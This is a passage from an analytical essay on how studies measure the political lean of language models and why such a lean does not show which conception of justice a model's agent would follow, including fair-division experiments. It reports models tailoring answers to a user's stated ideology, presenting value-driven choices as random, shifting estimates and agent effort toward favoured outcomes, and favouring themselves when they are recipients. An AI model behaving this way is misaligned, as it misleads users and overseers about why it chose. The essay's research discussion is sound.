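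The researchers then applied increasing pressure, ending with a claim that the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die if the model did not choose. The GPT-3.5 models mostly gave in, and the GPT-4 models hardly ever did. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions to choose but stopped complying when the threats began. Positions measured under such pressure are ones the model would not otherwise have taken.

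Small changes in the wording of the prompt also shifted the results. Röttger and colleagues gave two models the same statements but worded the request in ten ways, asking for their "view", "opinion", "perspective" and so on. Mistral's coordinates ranged from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5), and GPT-3.5's from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). Each range spans about three points, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart in 2020. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements. For example, when asked for its "thoughts", it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral, but when asked for its "view", it disagreed. Both models still stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant under all ten wordings.

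In a final experiment, the same two models wrote blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts, with an instruction to take a clear side. On about a third of the statements, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. No statement moved the other way. Röttger and colleagues describe the result as a shift to more right-leaning and more libertarian answers. But since every reversal ran from agreement to disagreement, part of the shift may come from the models being more likely to agree when choosing from a list, combined with the political direction in which those statements happened to be worded.

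These models are old, and newer ones may be steadier, but the objection to forced choices applies to both. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses the Political Compass because its fixed format makes large comparisons possible. The paper concedes that the scores describe positions on that test, not unconstrained political reasoning.

### Short answers to American questions

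For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, published in The Washington Post in June 2026, Schaul (2026) asked each model more than two dozen policy questions without multiple-choice options. He limited answers to 30 words, used no personalisation, and marked by hand whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The next table shows the percentages for four of the models, as reported by The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Business Today.

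| Model | Left-leaning only | Both sides | Right-leaning only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 17 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40 | 27 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 93 | 0 |

A fifth model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, gave only left-leaning arguments in 70 per cent of its answers. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab promotes as conservative, did so in half of its answers.

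All these percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, in which each answer counts for a little over 3 percentage points. Grok's apparent left lean would then be a difference of two answers, 12 against 10, which is too small to mean much. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to be due to chance. Schaul also asked every question five times and had another model sort the replies, and the shares stayed roughly the same.

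Readers would not always want both sides. For example, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer new territory for resources. The Decoder adds that the right-leaning position on some of the topics conflicts with scientific consensus, so a one-sided answer may sometimes reflect the evidence.

The questions came from a 2025 study by Sean Westwood's lab at Dartmouth College and researchers at Stanford University, which asked roughly 10,000 Americans whether models' answers seemed slanted. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) reports that the study found a significant left-leaning slant in nearly all of the 24 models. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes the study in the same way. Andrew Hall, one of the Stanford researchers, told Schaul that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party.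 Readers' ratings and Schaul's coding score answers differently, so their agreement is some evidence of a slant, but they are not independent tests because they use the same questions.

The companies disputed Schaul's findings. Google and OpenAI said they could not reproduce them. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company tests extensively for bias before each launch, and that 30-word answers don't reflect how most people use Claude, which usually has more room to give context. The replies Schaul quotes include no results from the companies' own evaluations to compare with his figures. The point about length is reasonable, though, because a model can hardly set out two positions on health insurance in 30 words.

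### Longer texts on Swedish questions

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) let models answer much more freely in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, they took 97 policy proposals from three voting advice applications and added ten of their own. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, policy briefs and social media captions, and with three framings. The prompt called the proposal a good idea, called it a bad idea, or, in the "neutral" framing, did neither. Six models received 24,717 prompts each, or 148,302 in all.

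Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the texts on a scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate category for refusals. The researchers converted the labels into numbers from +2 to −2 and averaged them to get each model's position on each proposal. They then measured the average distance between those positions and each party's. They haven't yet finished checking Gemini's labels against those of human coders.

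In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), all six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, at distances between 1.45 and 1.52. Grok was practically as close to the centre-right Moderates. No model was closer to one party than to another by a statistically significant margin, and Chalmers presents this as evidence that the models favour no party.

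That reading needs some care, because a model that always wrote balanced text would come out closest to the party with the mildest answers, whatever that party's politics. The applications record a party's position on each proposal as −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0. The balanced model would score 0 on every proposal, so it would be 1 away from a party that "agrees" and 2 away from one that "completely agrees". This effect could explain why GPT, which wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals, was equally close to the Social Democrats and the liberal Centre Party.

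The neutral framing raises a bigger problem. Bruinsma and colleagues' English example asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already requests one side. That would explain why no model wrote mostly negative texts on any neutrally framed proposal. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals point in opposite political directions. They seem to have argued for whatever the user appeared to want.

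Grok's results are harder to explain in this way, because it scored −0.46 on the third gender and +1.92 on the repeal. It supported deportation for minor offences and prison for children more than the others did. The two tests agree about Grok at least on gender, since it also took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights in the Washington Post test, according to The Decoder.

### Why the tests disagree

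Both tests included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, so a change in model version can't explain why DeepSeek looked strongly left-wing in one and unattached to any party in the other. The tests differ in at least four ways.

The first is the country. Sweden has higher taxes and a larger welfare state than the United States, so a position that counts as left-wing in the United States may be ordinary in Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar study with American parties, which used the same kind of writing task, all the models were closer to the Democrats. The second is length. The Swedish texts could run to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), enough for several hundred words.

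Results also depend on how responses are scored. Schaul recorded which side's arguments appeared, while Bruinsma and colleagues recorded support for a proposal as worded. An essay that supports a tax cut because it would help poor families might count as a mixture of left and right under Schaul's method but simply as support under the other. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the term "political bias" because it implies a departure from a neutral point that nobody has defined well.

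The studies also differ in how they handle refusals. Rozado repeated the question until the model answered, Röttger and colleagues counted refusals as a finding, and Bruinsma and colleagues excluded them when calculating positions. The exclusion hardly matters for the Swedish texts, where refusals were under 1 per cent, but it can matter a great deal elsewhere. In one 2026 experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59 per cent of prompts that described the user, and failed more often when the user was conservative. An average of the usable ratings would have mixed changes in the model's opinion with changes in how often it answered.

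No experiment has varied all four of these things separately with the same models, so their relative importance is unknown.

### Loaded words, premises and users

That experiment comes from *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether political cues in a question push a model in a predictable direction. The researchers tested ten models on ten disputed topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They wrote two versions of each question that differed only in vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". A second set of questions contained opposing premises, for example that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow. The models answered in multiple choice and in free text, and the researchers scored the answers on a five-point scale.

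The models' answers shifted in the direction of the cues. Across all ten models, answers differed by an average of 0.74 points between the two vocabularies and 1.14 points between the two kinds of premise. The difference between premises is harder to interpret because the opposing statements made different claims, and a model could agree, without contradicting itself, that immigrants use hospitals and that they pay taxes. Vocabulary had the largest effect on questions about Gaza and gun control and the smallest on questions about immigration.

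A gap of this size can turn support into opposition. Among the seven open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, changing the vocabulary reversed the model's position in 16.9 per cent of pairs. The overall figure for the three closed models was 4.2 per cent, but GPT-6 Luna's position reversed in 20.9 per cent of its multiple-choice pairs, while those of Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in less than 1 per cent. Reversals were rarer in free text, though the rate depended heavily on which model scored the answers.

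Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also described the user to the model before asking ordinary election-survey questions. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect on the answers, but stated ideology had a clear effect. Answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. This supports Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that models adapt to the politics of the person asking.

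The two studies differ on which direction models move in more easily. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, a conservative introduction had a much larger effect than a progressive one. In the other study, answers moved 0.74 points from the baseline in response to vocabulary and premises from the side that liberal users also moved them towards, but only 0.23 points in response to those from the other side. The studies used different cues and measures, so both results could be right, but neither supports a general rule that models give way more readily to conservatives.

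An instruction to an agent can contain similar cues. Suppose one official asks for a just way to "give taxpayers their money back" and another asks for a just way to "invest the public's money." Only the first request describes the money as a refund. If agents react as these models did, the two officials could get different plans while believing that they had left the decision open.

### The task around the question

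*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's preferences change with the writing task it is given. Five models chose between pairs of options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The questions were about countries and valuable outcomes, so the results are not positions on a left-right scale, but they bear directly on whether a model has fixed preferences.

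In the first experiment by Trhlik and colleagues, the models compared 15 countries on matters such as which has better "vibes" or is more democratic. Rankings from different tasks, compared two at a time, differed significantly in 37 per cent of comparisons. The figure was also 37 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B, on which the researchers ran further checks. Paraphrasing the question produced significant differences in 10 per cent of that model's comparisons, and changing the randomness of its output did so in 5 per cent. So changing the task affected the rankings more than the sort of rewording that researchers usually check.

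The second experiment used 50 outcomes, including lives saved, sums of money and a model's own shutdown. Trhlik and colleagues used the model's choices to calculate a utility for each outcome, which is higher the more often the model prefers that outcome. They fixed the utility of "no change" at zero. The overall order of outcomes changed little between tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean identical orders. However, 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks.

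The exchange rates were even less stable. Dividing one outcome's utility by another's gives the number of units of the second that the model treats as worth one of the first. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Some pairs varied by a factor of 30 or more, but those extremes are not very informative, because a ratio can become enormous when the second outcome's utility is near zero. Some rankings also changed with the task. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for none of them when it was writing a news article or a Reddit post, or when it had no task.

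In the country rankings, every model leaned more towards richer countries than its own mean when it had no task, and less in the video-script setting, so the no-task results were not an average of the others. Most political tests use something close to the no-task setting, which agents almost never work in.

### Longer exchanges and remembered users

Agents also act over many steps, and Khetan and Khetan's PoliticsBench tests models in role plays where the pressure to take a side increases. In one, the model's city declares itself a sanctuary for migrants. The model first describes its reaction, then weighs conflicting loyalties, names what it will not give up as a deadline approaches, and explains what it sacrificed. Three other models score each stage for ten values, five liberal and five conservative, and combine the scores on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

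Seven of the eight models averaged between about 25 and 39, and Grok averaged −8, not significantly different from zero. The judges gave a deliberately balanced answer a score of about 15, so these averages overstate the lean to the left. Relative to the balanced answer, the seven models lean left by roughly 10 to 23 points, and Grok leans right by a similar amount.

From the first stage to the last, no model moved by more than 8.5 points on this 200-point scale. But pressure made the models more committed to their choices. Khetan and Khetan had the judges rate commitment from 0 to 5, and it rose from 3.1 for a direct political question to 4.5 during the role plays. Scores also varied more between paraphrases of the same scenario in the later stages. A long task may therefore make a model's choices firmer and more dependent on details of the situation without much changing the direction of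 its lean.

Deployed chatbots can also draw on earlier conversations with a user. In the days before the American elections of November 2026, Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 people in five states put political questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts, twice with this memory switched on and twice with it off. Two models from different companies rated the answers from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans) and were not told which answers had used memory. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers counted only the difference between the two settings that exceeded the variation within each setting.

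Preliminary results in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) show that memory had a small but real effect. It changed the slant by about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, and on average moved answers towards the user's own party. Individual answers could change much more. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, got a balanced answer with memory off and a recommendation to vote for the Democratic candidate with it on. Only 2 of 576 answers about voting contained such a recommendation.

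The average effect is far smaller than the one Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found, even though the rating scale is longer. They explicitly told their models the user's ideology just before asking a question of opinion. ChatGPT had only what people had mentioned in the past, and many of the questions were about facts concerning candidates.

### One lean or a range

The case for treating a model's political lean as a single quantity is that it keeps showing up in the same direction. Tests with different statements, formats and judges put most chat models left of the American centre, and the long role plays hardly changed their positions. Röttger and colleagues also found some statements on which a model gave the same answer however they asked. These regularities would be hard to explain if a model were only echoing each prompt.

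The size of the lean, however, depends on the country, the length of the answer, the vocabulary, the task and what the model knows about the user. On particular issues, these factors can reverse which side the model takes. A range therefore describes the lean better than a single score. The width of the range also differs between models, as the contrast between GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 shows, so two models with the same average could behave very differently when people use loaded words. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims to the setting of the test. For example, "GPT-5.5 leans left" would become "GPT-5.5 gives mostly left-leaning arguments when it answers American policy questions in 30 words for a user it knows nothing about".

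The official with a surplus to spend needs results from circumstances like her own, in which an agent has her instructions, operates amid her region's politics, and is working with her accounts and emails. None of these tests put a model in those circumstances.

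## Why a political lean does not settle which conception a model holds

Suppose the official learns that her agent's model leans left on most political tests, and concludes that it will spend the surplus as Rawls would want. Her argument has three premises:

1. The model's answers to political questions lean one way.
2. Those answers express a conception of justice.
3. The same conception governs what the model does when a goal leaves "justly" undefined.

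If all three are true, the lean reveals the model's default conception.

Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) already make much of this argument in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*. They asked seven chatbots to rank five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) and gave them a dozen scales of political ideology. Every model put care first and fairness second, and all but Gemini leaned left on the scales overall. The paper suggests that the models may indirectly echo Rawls's veil of ignorance, because they have no class, race or gender in the human sense and tend to look for the best outcome for everyone concerned.

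But a utilitarian also wants the best outcome for everyone. Neuman and colleagues also compare the models' outlook with "the point of view of the universe", a phrase from the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, so the same scores reminded them of two rival theories. They say that utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and Rawls's theory all fit closely with care and fairness. If so, a model's high ranking of care and fairness can't show which of these theories it follows.

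The premise about the lean is the safest of the three, if it allows for variation by country, wording and task. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which covers eight open-weight models in 14 languages, concludes that a single run of the Political Compass test does not reliably show a model's position. The official can address this by running several tests in several forms, but that will not resolve the problems with the other two premises.

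### One lean, several conceptions

A utilitarian who measures well-being by the logarithm of income adds the logarithms for the three groups. The next table compares this sum with total income and with the income of the poor, which is the maximin criterion.

| Plan | Total income | Sum of logarithms | Income of the poor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth | 138 | 10.57 | 12 |
| Targeted aid | 116 | 10.60 | 20 |
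| Refund | 135 | 10.32 | 10 |
| Levelling | 87 | 9.97 | 19 |

Targeted aid ranks first by both maximin and the sum of logarithms, so an agent that chooses it could be following either conception. Levelling is a close second by maximin but last by the sum of logarithms, so a choice among a different set of plans could show which rule the agent follows.

Survey questions have the same weakness. A utilitarian would support taxing the rich and spending the money on the poor because the money does more good for the poor, and a follower of maximin would support it because the poor are worst off. Someone who believes in sufficiency would support it because some people do not have enough, and an egalitarian because it narrows the gap. All four would get a left-wing score, and a hundred similar questions would produce a very stable lean without separating them.

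People with the same conception can also lean in different political directions, because their views on policy depend on what they believe about the economy. Someone who follows maximin and thinks that low business taxes are the best way to raise the wages of the poorest will give right-leaning answers about tax. Asghari and Biały point out in *Triangles, Justice, and AI* that some interpreters have seen Rawls as a defender of the American welfare state and others as an ally of trickle-down economics.

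### Four explanations of impartial-sounding answers

A model might also give left-leaning answers without following any principle of justice. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, sets out four explanations of why a model's moral judgements might sound impartial:

- The model reasons as Rawls recommends, protecting basic liberties and the worst off regardless of which group they belong to.
- It averages the positions in its training text.
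- It reproduces the dominant discourse of educated, English-language institutions such as universities, courts and newspapers.
- Its post-training rewarded universal language about safety, fairness and inclusion.

A recommendation to redistribute income fits all four conceptions. A model's default conception is a matter of behaviour, so the differences between the four matter only because they predict different choices in unfamiliar cases. Neuman proposes tests that use such cases.

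In the default condition of his design, the model gets no identity. In the situated conditions, the prompt tells the model that it is rich or poor, an employer or a worker, or a member of a racial majority or minority. In the veiled condition, the model will occupy a position that the prompt does not specify. A model that reasons as Rawls recommends should choose much the same policy whichever identity it is given.

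The veil does not by itself lead to Rawls's principles. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that a person who has an equal chance of becoming anyone and maximises expected utility will choose utilitarianism. In the surplus case, that person picks growth if utility equals income, because average income is $46,000 under growth and about $39,000 under targeted aid. If utility is the logarithm of income, they pick targeted aid, which is also the maximin choice.

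Neuman therefore wants one veiled condition with equal chances and another with chances that match each group's size. If the poor and the rich were each a fifth of the region and the middle group three fifths, the average logarithm would be 3.55 under growth and 3.49 under targeted aid. The utilitarian would then switch to growth, while a follower of maximin would stay with targeted aid.

Neuman's other main test uses invented groups, the Orins, Belans and Taves, each with a stated size, income, health and exposure to risk. If the model's choice changes when researchers attach familiar labels such as "Black" or "Christian" to the same facts, it is responding to the labels. Researchers could also describe a society in which the historically dominant group is now the poorest. Rawls's principles favour helping that group, whereas a model that repeats what is commonly said might still favour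 the group that people usually regard as disadvantaged. Neuman would also compare base models with their tuned versions to find out what post-training contributes.

The veiled condition has its own weakness, since a model could recognise the veil of ignorance, one of the best-known thought experiments in philosophy, and supply Rawls's answer from memory. *Justice After Identity* is also an unpublished draft, and its tests are still proposals. The text contains no results, despite the abstract's promise of data comparing people, base models and tuned models.

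### Knowing a theory and defaulting to it

Asghari and Biały tested how well seven models, most of them leading models as of December 2024, could apply Rawls and Nozick to a new case. They first checked how familiar four of the models were with the texts by measuring perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a passage well. A famous passage from Rawls scored between 2.3 and 4.0, and one from Nozick scored between 3.2 and 13.9. An arbitrary quotation from a colleague scored at least 140.

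They then described a world of sentient flat shapes. Shapes with fewer angles get onto the Highest Council more easily, though no shape chooses its number of angles. They asked each model how to make this world just according to Rawls, and then according to Nozick, and graded the answers much as they would student essays.

Five of the seven models were graded as applying Rawls's theory to the shapes, and four as applying Nozick's. These grades slightly overstate the results, because one of the five, Llama 3.1 8B, wrongly identified shapes with few angles as disadvantaged and attributed maximin to Nozick. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-preview did best. It inferred, for example, that triangles might keep their advantage under Rawls's theory if the council used its power to benefit shapes with more angles.

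Every prompt named the philosopher, so the experiment doesn't show which theory a model would use when no philosopher is named. QwQ did well with both Rawls and Nozick, but it could not default to both where they conflict. A model also doesn't need to know a theory well to default to it. Gemma 2 27B recalled Nozick's ideas poorly but still applied them correctly. As models improve, they will presumably be able to explain all the main theories of justice, but that won't show which one they act on.

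### From answers to actions

Even if a model's answers expressed a single conception, the official would still need to know whether the model acts on it. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models' stated political positions with their votes on concrete proposals in Swiss politics. Barmettler gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a voting advice application, and found that they generally agreed most with parties on the left. He then asked leading models to vote yes or no on 48 real national referendums, based mainly on the government's short summaries. The eight models in this analysis agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict whether it sided with the left or the right in the referendums (rank correlation −0.25, p = 0.55).

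Grok voted no in 45 of the 48 referendums and Mistral in 40, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Barmettler interprets this as aversion to change, which a left-right score would not measure. An agent with the same tendency might leave the surplus in the bank.

The result is tentative, partly because eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The referendums also took place between 2021 and 2026, so the models' training text may have included many of the results. GPT-5.4 matched the outcome in 47 of the 48 referendums, including 12 of the 13 closest, which is hard to explain by political judgement alone. A model that repeated known results would look centrist if centre parties tend to be on the winning side.

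*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of ranking the values of eight open models. One used questionnaires designed for people. The other used the probability each model assigned to ready-made replies to real requests, after human raters had linked those replies to particular values. Two questionnaires gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between questionnaires and replies was only about 0.3. Among people, questionnaire results did help predict which replies they found close to their own thinking. Song and colleagues think the models' two rankings differ partly because a questionnaire makes it obvious which value each item is about. When they disguised this, the models answered less consistently.

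The measured gap between a model's stated values and its choices depends on which answers researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values from a list of 16, which included justice, and then gave them dilemmas in which the values conflicted. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, its two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2. This rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract pairs, which removed its weaker preferences from the ranking. When models could also avoid choosing in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. An agent that has to spend the money by the end of the day is closer to the forced dilemmas, so the 0.7 figure may be the relevant one. But instructing the models to follow their own stated rankings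 did not reliably make their choices match those rankings, and it made the match worse for Claude models.

Explicit reasoning does not reliably close the gap between the values a model states and what it does. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports a mismatch between models' stated values and the dialogue they wrote across 4,941 scenarios, even when they reasoned about their values first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue worked better than intervening in the reasoning. An agent may therefore write a careful paragraph about the worst off and then choose a plan that does not put them first.

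All these experiments measure only what models write. In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models the same value conflicts as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, and found clearly different priorities in the two formats. The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, also affected the results. In the agent tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put loyalty first, care second and fairness third. The older Claude Sonnet 4 had put care first and loyalty third when Neuman and colleagues asked it for a ranking. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different versions and methods. The benchmark also tests conflicts between broad values, not between rival conceptions of justice, so it doesn't show how an agent would spend a surplus.

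### How much a lean is worth as evidence

A defender of the official could reply that a lean is still some evidence, and some experiments support this. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models which leisure activities they preferred, and separately asked them to choose activities at random for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the activities they had rated highly, while mostly presenting the choice as random. In an exploratory experiment closer to the surplus case, agents put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

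Values can also affect a model's estimates. When a user promised to donate to a good cause if an estimate fell on one side of a threshold, most models' estimates shifted towards that side. Betley and colleagues describe many of the biases they found as small. Still, an agent that favours the poor might underestimate total income under both growth and the refund, and then recommend targeted aid as the plan with the highest total. The agent would appear to the official to be simply maximising income, but using a bad forecast.

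As an invented example, suppose she initially thinks the model is equally likely to follow maximin, equality, the utilitarian rule with logarithms or the entitlement view. Suppose also that a model has a 90 per cent chance of leaning left if it follows maximin or equality, 80 per cent if it follows the utilitarian rule and 20 per cent if it follows the entitlement view. Once she learns that the model leans left, the probability of the entitlement view falls from 25 per cent to about 7. The other three end up between 29 and 32 per cent, so the lean does little to help her distinguish among them.

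This calculation assumes that the agent acts on the conception behind its answers. If there is an even chance that its answers are unrelated to its actions, the probability that it acts on the entitlement view falls only to about 16 per cent. So the official has some reason to doubt that the agent will choose the refund, but almost no basis for predicting whether it will choose targeted aid or levelling, although that choice changes the rich group's income by 25 thousand dollars a year.

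## Which principle models follow when they divide goods

Experiments in dividing goods can distinguish between conceptions of justice that share a political lean, because the researcher controls what is divided and how much each person wants it.

### Five criteria on one small example

The criteria come from the mathematics of fair division, in which each person assigns a numerical value to every good. An indivisible good, such as a bicycle, goes to one person or to nobody.

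- **Envy-freeness:** nobody would rather have another person's share than their own.
- **Pareto efficiency:** no other division would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.
- **Equitability:** the gap between the best-off and the worst-off person is as small as possible.
- **Maximin:** the worst-off person does as well as possible.
- **Total welfare:** the sum of everyone's values is as high as possible.

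In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) illustrate these criteria with two people and three goods. The people are here called Ana and Ben, and the goods are a bicycle, a guitar and a tent. Ana values them at 45, 20 and 35, and Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25. The table shows four possible divisions, two of which leave a good unused.

| Ana gets | Ben gets | Ana's value | Ben's value | Criteria met |
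| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bicycle | Guitar | 45 | 40 | Envy-freeness |
| Tent | Bicycle | 35 | 35 | Equitability |
| Bicycle | Guitar and tent | 45 | 65 | Maximin, Pareto efficiency |
| Bicycle and tent | Guitar | 80 | 40 | Total welfare, Pareto efficiency |

In the first division nobody gets the tent, although both of them want it. If Ana had it, Ben would value her share at 60 and his own at 40. If Ben had it, Ana would value his share at 55 and her own at 45. Every envy-free division here leaves at least one of the three goods unassigned. The equal division gives each of them something they value at 35 and leaves the guitar unassigned, but Ana envies Ben his bicycle.

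Envy-freeness and Pareto efficiency use only one person's values at a time. The other three criteria, which correspond to equality of outcome, maximin and utilitarianism, assume that a value of 45 to Ana means as much as a value of 45 to Ben.

### Four models and ten problems

Hosseini and Khanna took ten problems from a 2007 questionnaire study by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe, which provided human answers for comparison. Each problem has a few people and three to six goods. Some create a conflict between efficiency and fairness by giving a reason to throw a good away, and others create one between equitability and envy-freeness. Three add a sum of money, and in two the person who decides is also a recipient. Hosseini and Khanna gave each problem 100 times to four models from 2024 and asked for the fairest division.

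A division can meet several criteria at once. The next table gives the two most common combinations across all ten problems.

| Who divided | Most common | Second most common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | Perfect equality only (12.4%) | Envy-freeness only (9.9%) |
| GPT-4o | Pareto efficiency only (20.4%) | Total welfare (11.2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Pareto efficiency only (14.9%) | Envy-freeness and Pareto efficiency (14.8%) |
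| Llama 3 70B | Total welfare (30.8%) | Pareto efficiency only (26%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Envy-freeness only (19%) | Pareto efficiency only (16.8%) |

People disagreed a good deal. Their most common combination accounts for only an eighth of their answers, but it is not among the five most common for any of the models. One problem had a single perfectly equal division, which 32.6 per cent of people chose. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. Hosseini and Khanna then changed two problems so that every other division became much more unequal, and the models still ignored the equal one.

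Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced an envy-free division in 51.1 per cent of its answers, compared with 43.8 per cent for people, including divisions that also met other criteria. The other three models did so less often than people. Claude tended to give each person one good that they valued highly, and to discard the rest if necessary. All the models gave maximin lower priority than envy-freeness, mostly following it when choosing among divisions that were already envy-free.

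In one of the problems with money, the equal division differs from the envy-free one. Three people can each take a good, which they value at 45, 40 and 45 respectively, with 5 units of money left to give out. If the second person gets the money, everyone has 45, but the third person envies the first because she values his good at 50. Giving her the money instead removes the envy but leaves the second person with 40. The total is 135 either way. Among human respondents, 55.1 per cent chose the equal outcome and 12.7 per cent the envy-free one. GPT-4o chose the equal outcome in 8 per cent of its answers and never chose the envy-free one. Gemini chose the equal outcome in 2 per cent and the envy-free one in 4 per cent, while Claude and Llama never chose either.

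The models' answers also depended on their instructions and on whether they were recipients themselves. Without an explicit request for fairness, they tended to maximise total welfare. When Hosseini and Khanna made the model one of the recipients in a problem with the same structure, every model's answers changed significantly, but people's did not. The models sometimes favoured themselves and sometimes gave up value to help others.

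### When a miscalculation looks like a principle

These results might show how the models calculate rather than what they count as fair. According to their explanations, they often handed out goods one by one to people who valued them highly. In the example with Ana and Ben, if each good goes to whoever values it most, Ana gets the bicycle and the tent and Ben gets the guitar. This division has the highest total welfare, so the choices of a model using this shortcut look utilitarian even if it never adds up the totals. An equal division is harder to find because it usually requires comparing whole divisions.

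Hosseini and Khanna's other experiments support this objection for two of the models. In five problems they replaced the open request with a short menu of divisions, mostly ones that people had often chosen. GPT-4o selected the perfectly equal division more than 60 per cent of the time in every problem, and Claude did so more than 70 per cent of the time in all but one. In one problem, GPT-4o had produced the equal division only once in 100 attempts and Claude never had, but both picked it from the menu more than 80 per cent of the time. Both models also preferred low inequality on a menu with much larger gaps.

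Llama and Gemini did not change in the same way. Llama picked the equal division in less than 1 per cent of its answers and Gemini in less than 2 per cent. Gemini most often picked the division with the highest total. Because the models no longer had to search for a division themselves, it is harder to attribute their rare choice of equality to poor arithmetic, although they could still have misjudged the options they were given.

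An experiment with explicit instructions also suggests that these models could not reliably find equal divisions. When told in the prompt that it cared about minimising inequality, GPT-4o succeeded in about 17 per cent of its answers, and the other models did much worse. If a model cannot produce an equal division when told to, its failure to produce one when asked for a fair division is weak evidence of what it means by "fair".

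A model that always misses the equal division behaves like one that rejects it, so the person who receives the division may not care which is the case. But the two models would behave differently as soon as the task became easier. An agent that can run code could list every way to divide a few goods and choose from the list. If it ran on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it might then follow a different principle than it does unaided.

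### Judging one's own share

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on an easier calculation. Each model played one of four pirates sharing ten items. It was given its own value for each item and the list of items it had received, and then judged its share. A share is proportional if its recipient values it at no less than an equal fraction of the total. For example, one pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket, together worth $73 to it. This share is proportional because a quarter of the treasure is worth $59.

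The division may still not be envy-free. Suppose another pirate has the diamond, the radio and the basketball, which the first pirate values at $100. Removing the diamond would reduce that value to $62 and end the envy, so the division meets a weaker standard called envy-freeness up to one good. Han and colleagues used several such relaxed standards because an envy-free division of indivisible goods often does not exist.

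The comparison with people is unusually well controlled. 150 people each answered ten questions, and seven models then answered the same questions in the same order, with their own earlier answers in view. The models' answers matched those of the corresponding person 55 to 67 per cent of the time. Phi-4, a small model, matched most often, while GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest of the seven, matched 61 per cent of the time. Agreement was highest when the share was very small or very large, and people also agreed most with each other in those cases.

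People and models ranked the criteria in the same order, with envy-freeness first, proportionality second and the relaxed standards last. But people accepted shares that met only a relaxed standard about half the time, while most models did so far less often and the most advanced reasoning models almost never did. Arithmetic errors are unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern. A model negotiating for someone could therefore turn down a division that the person would have accepted.

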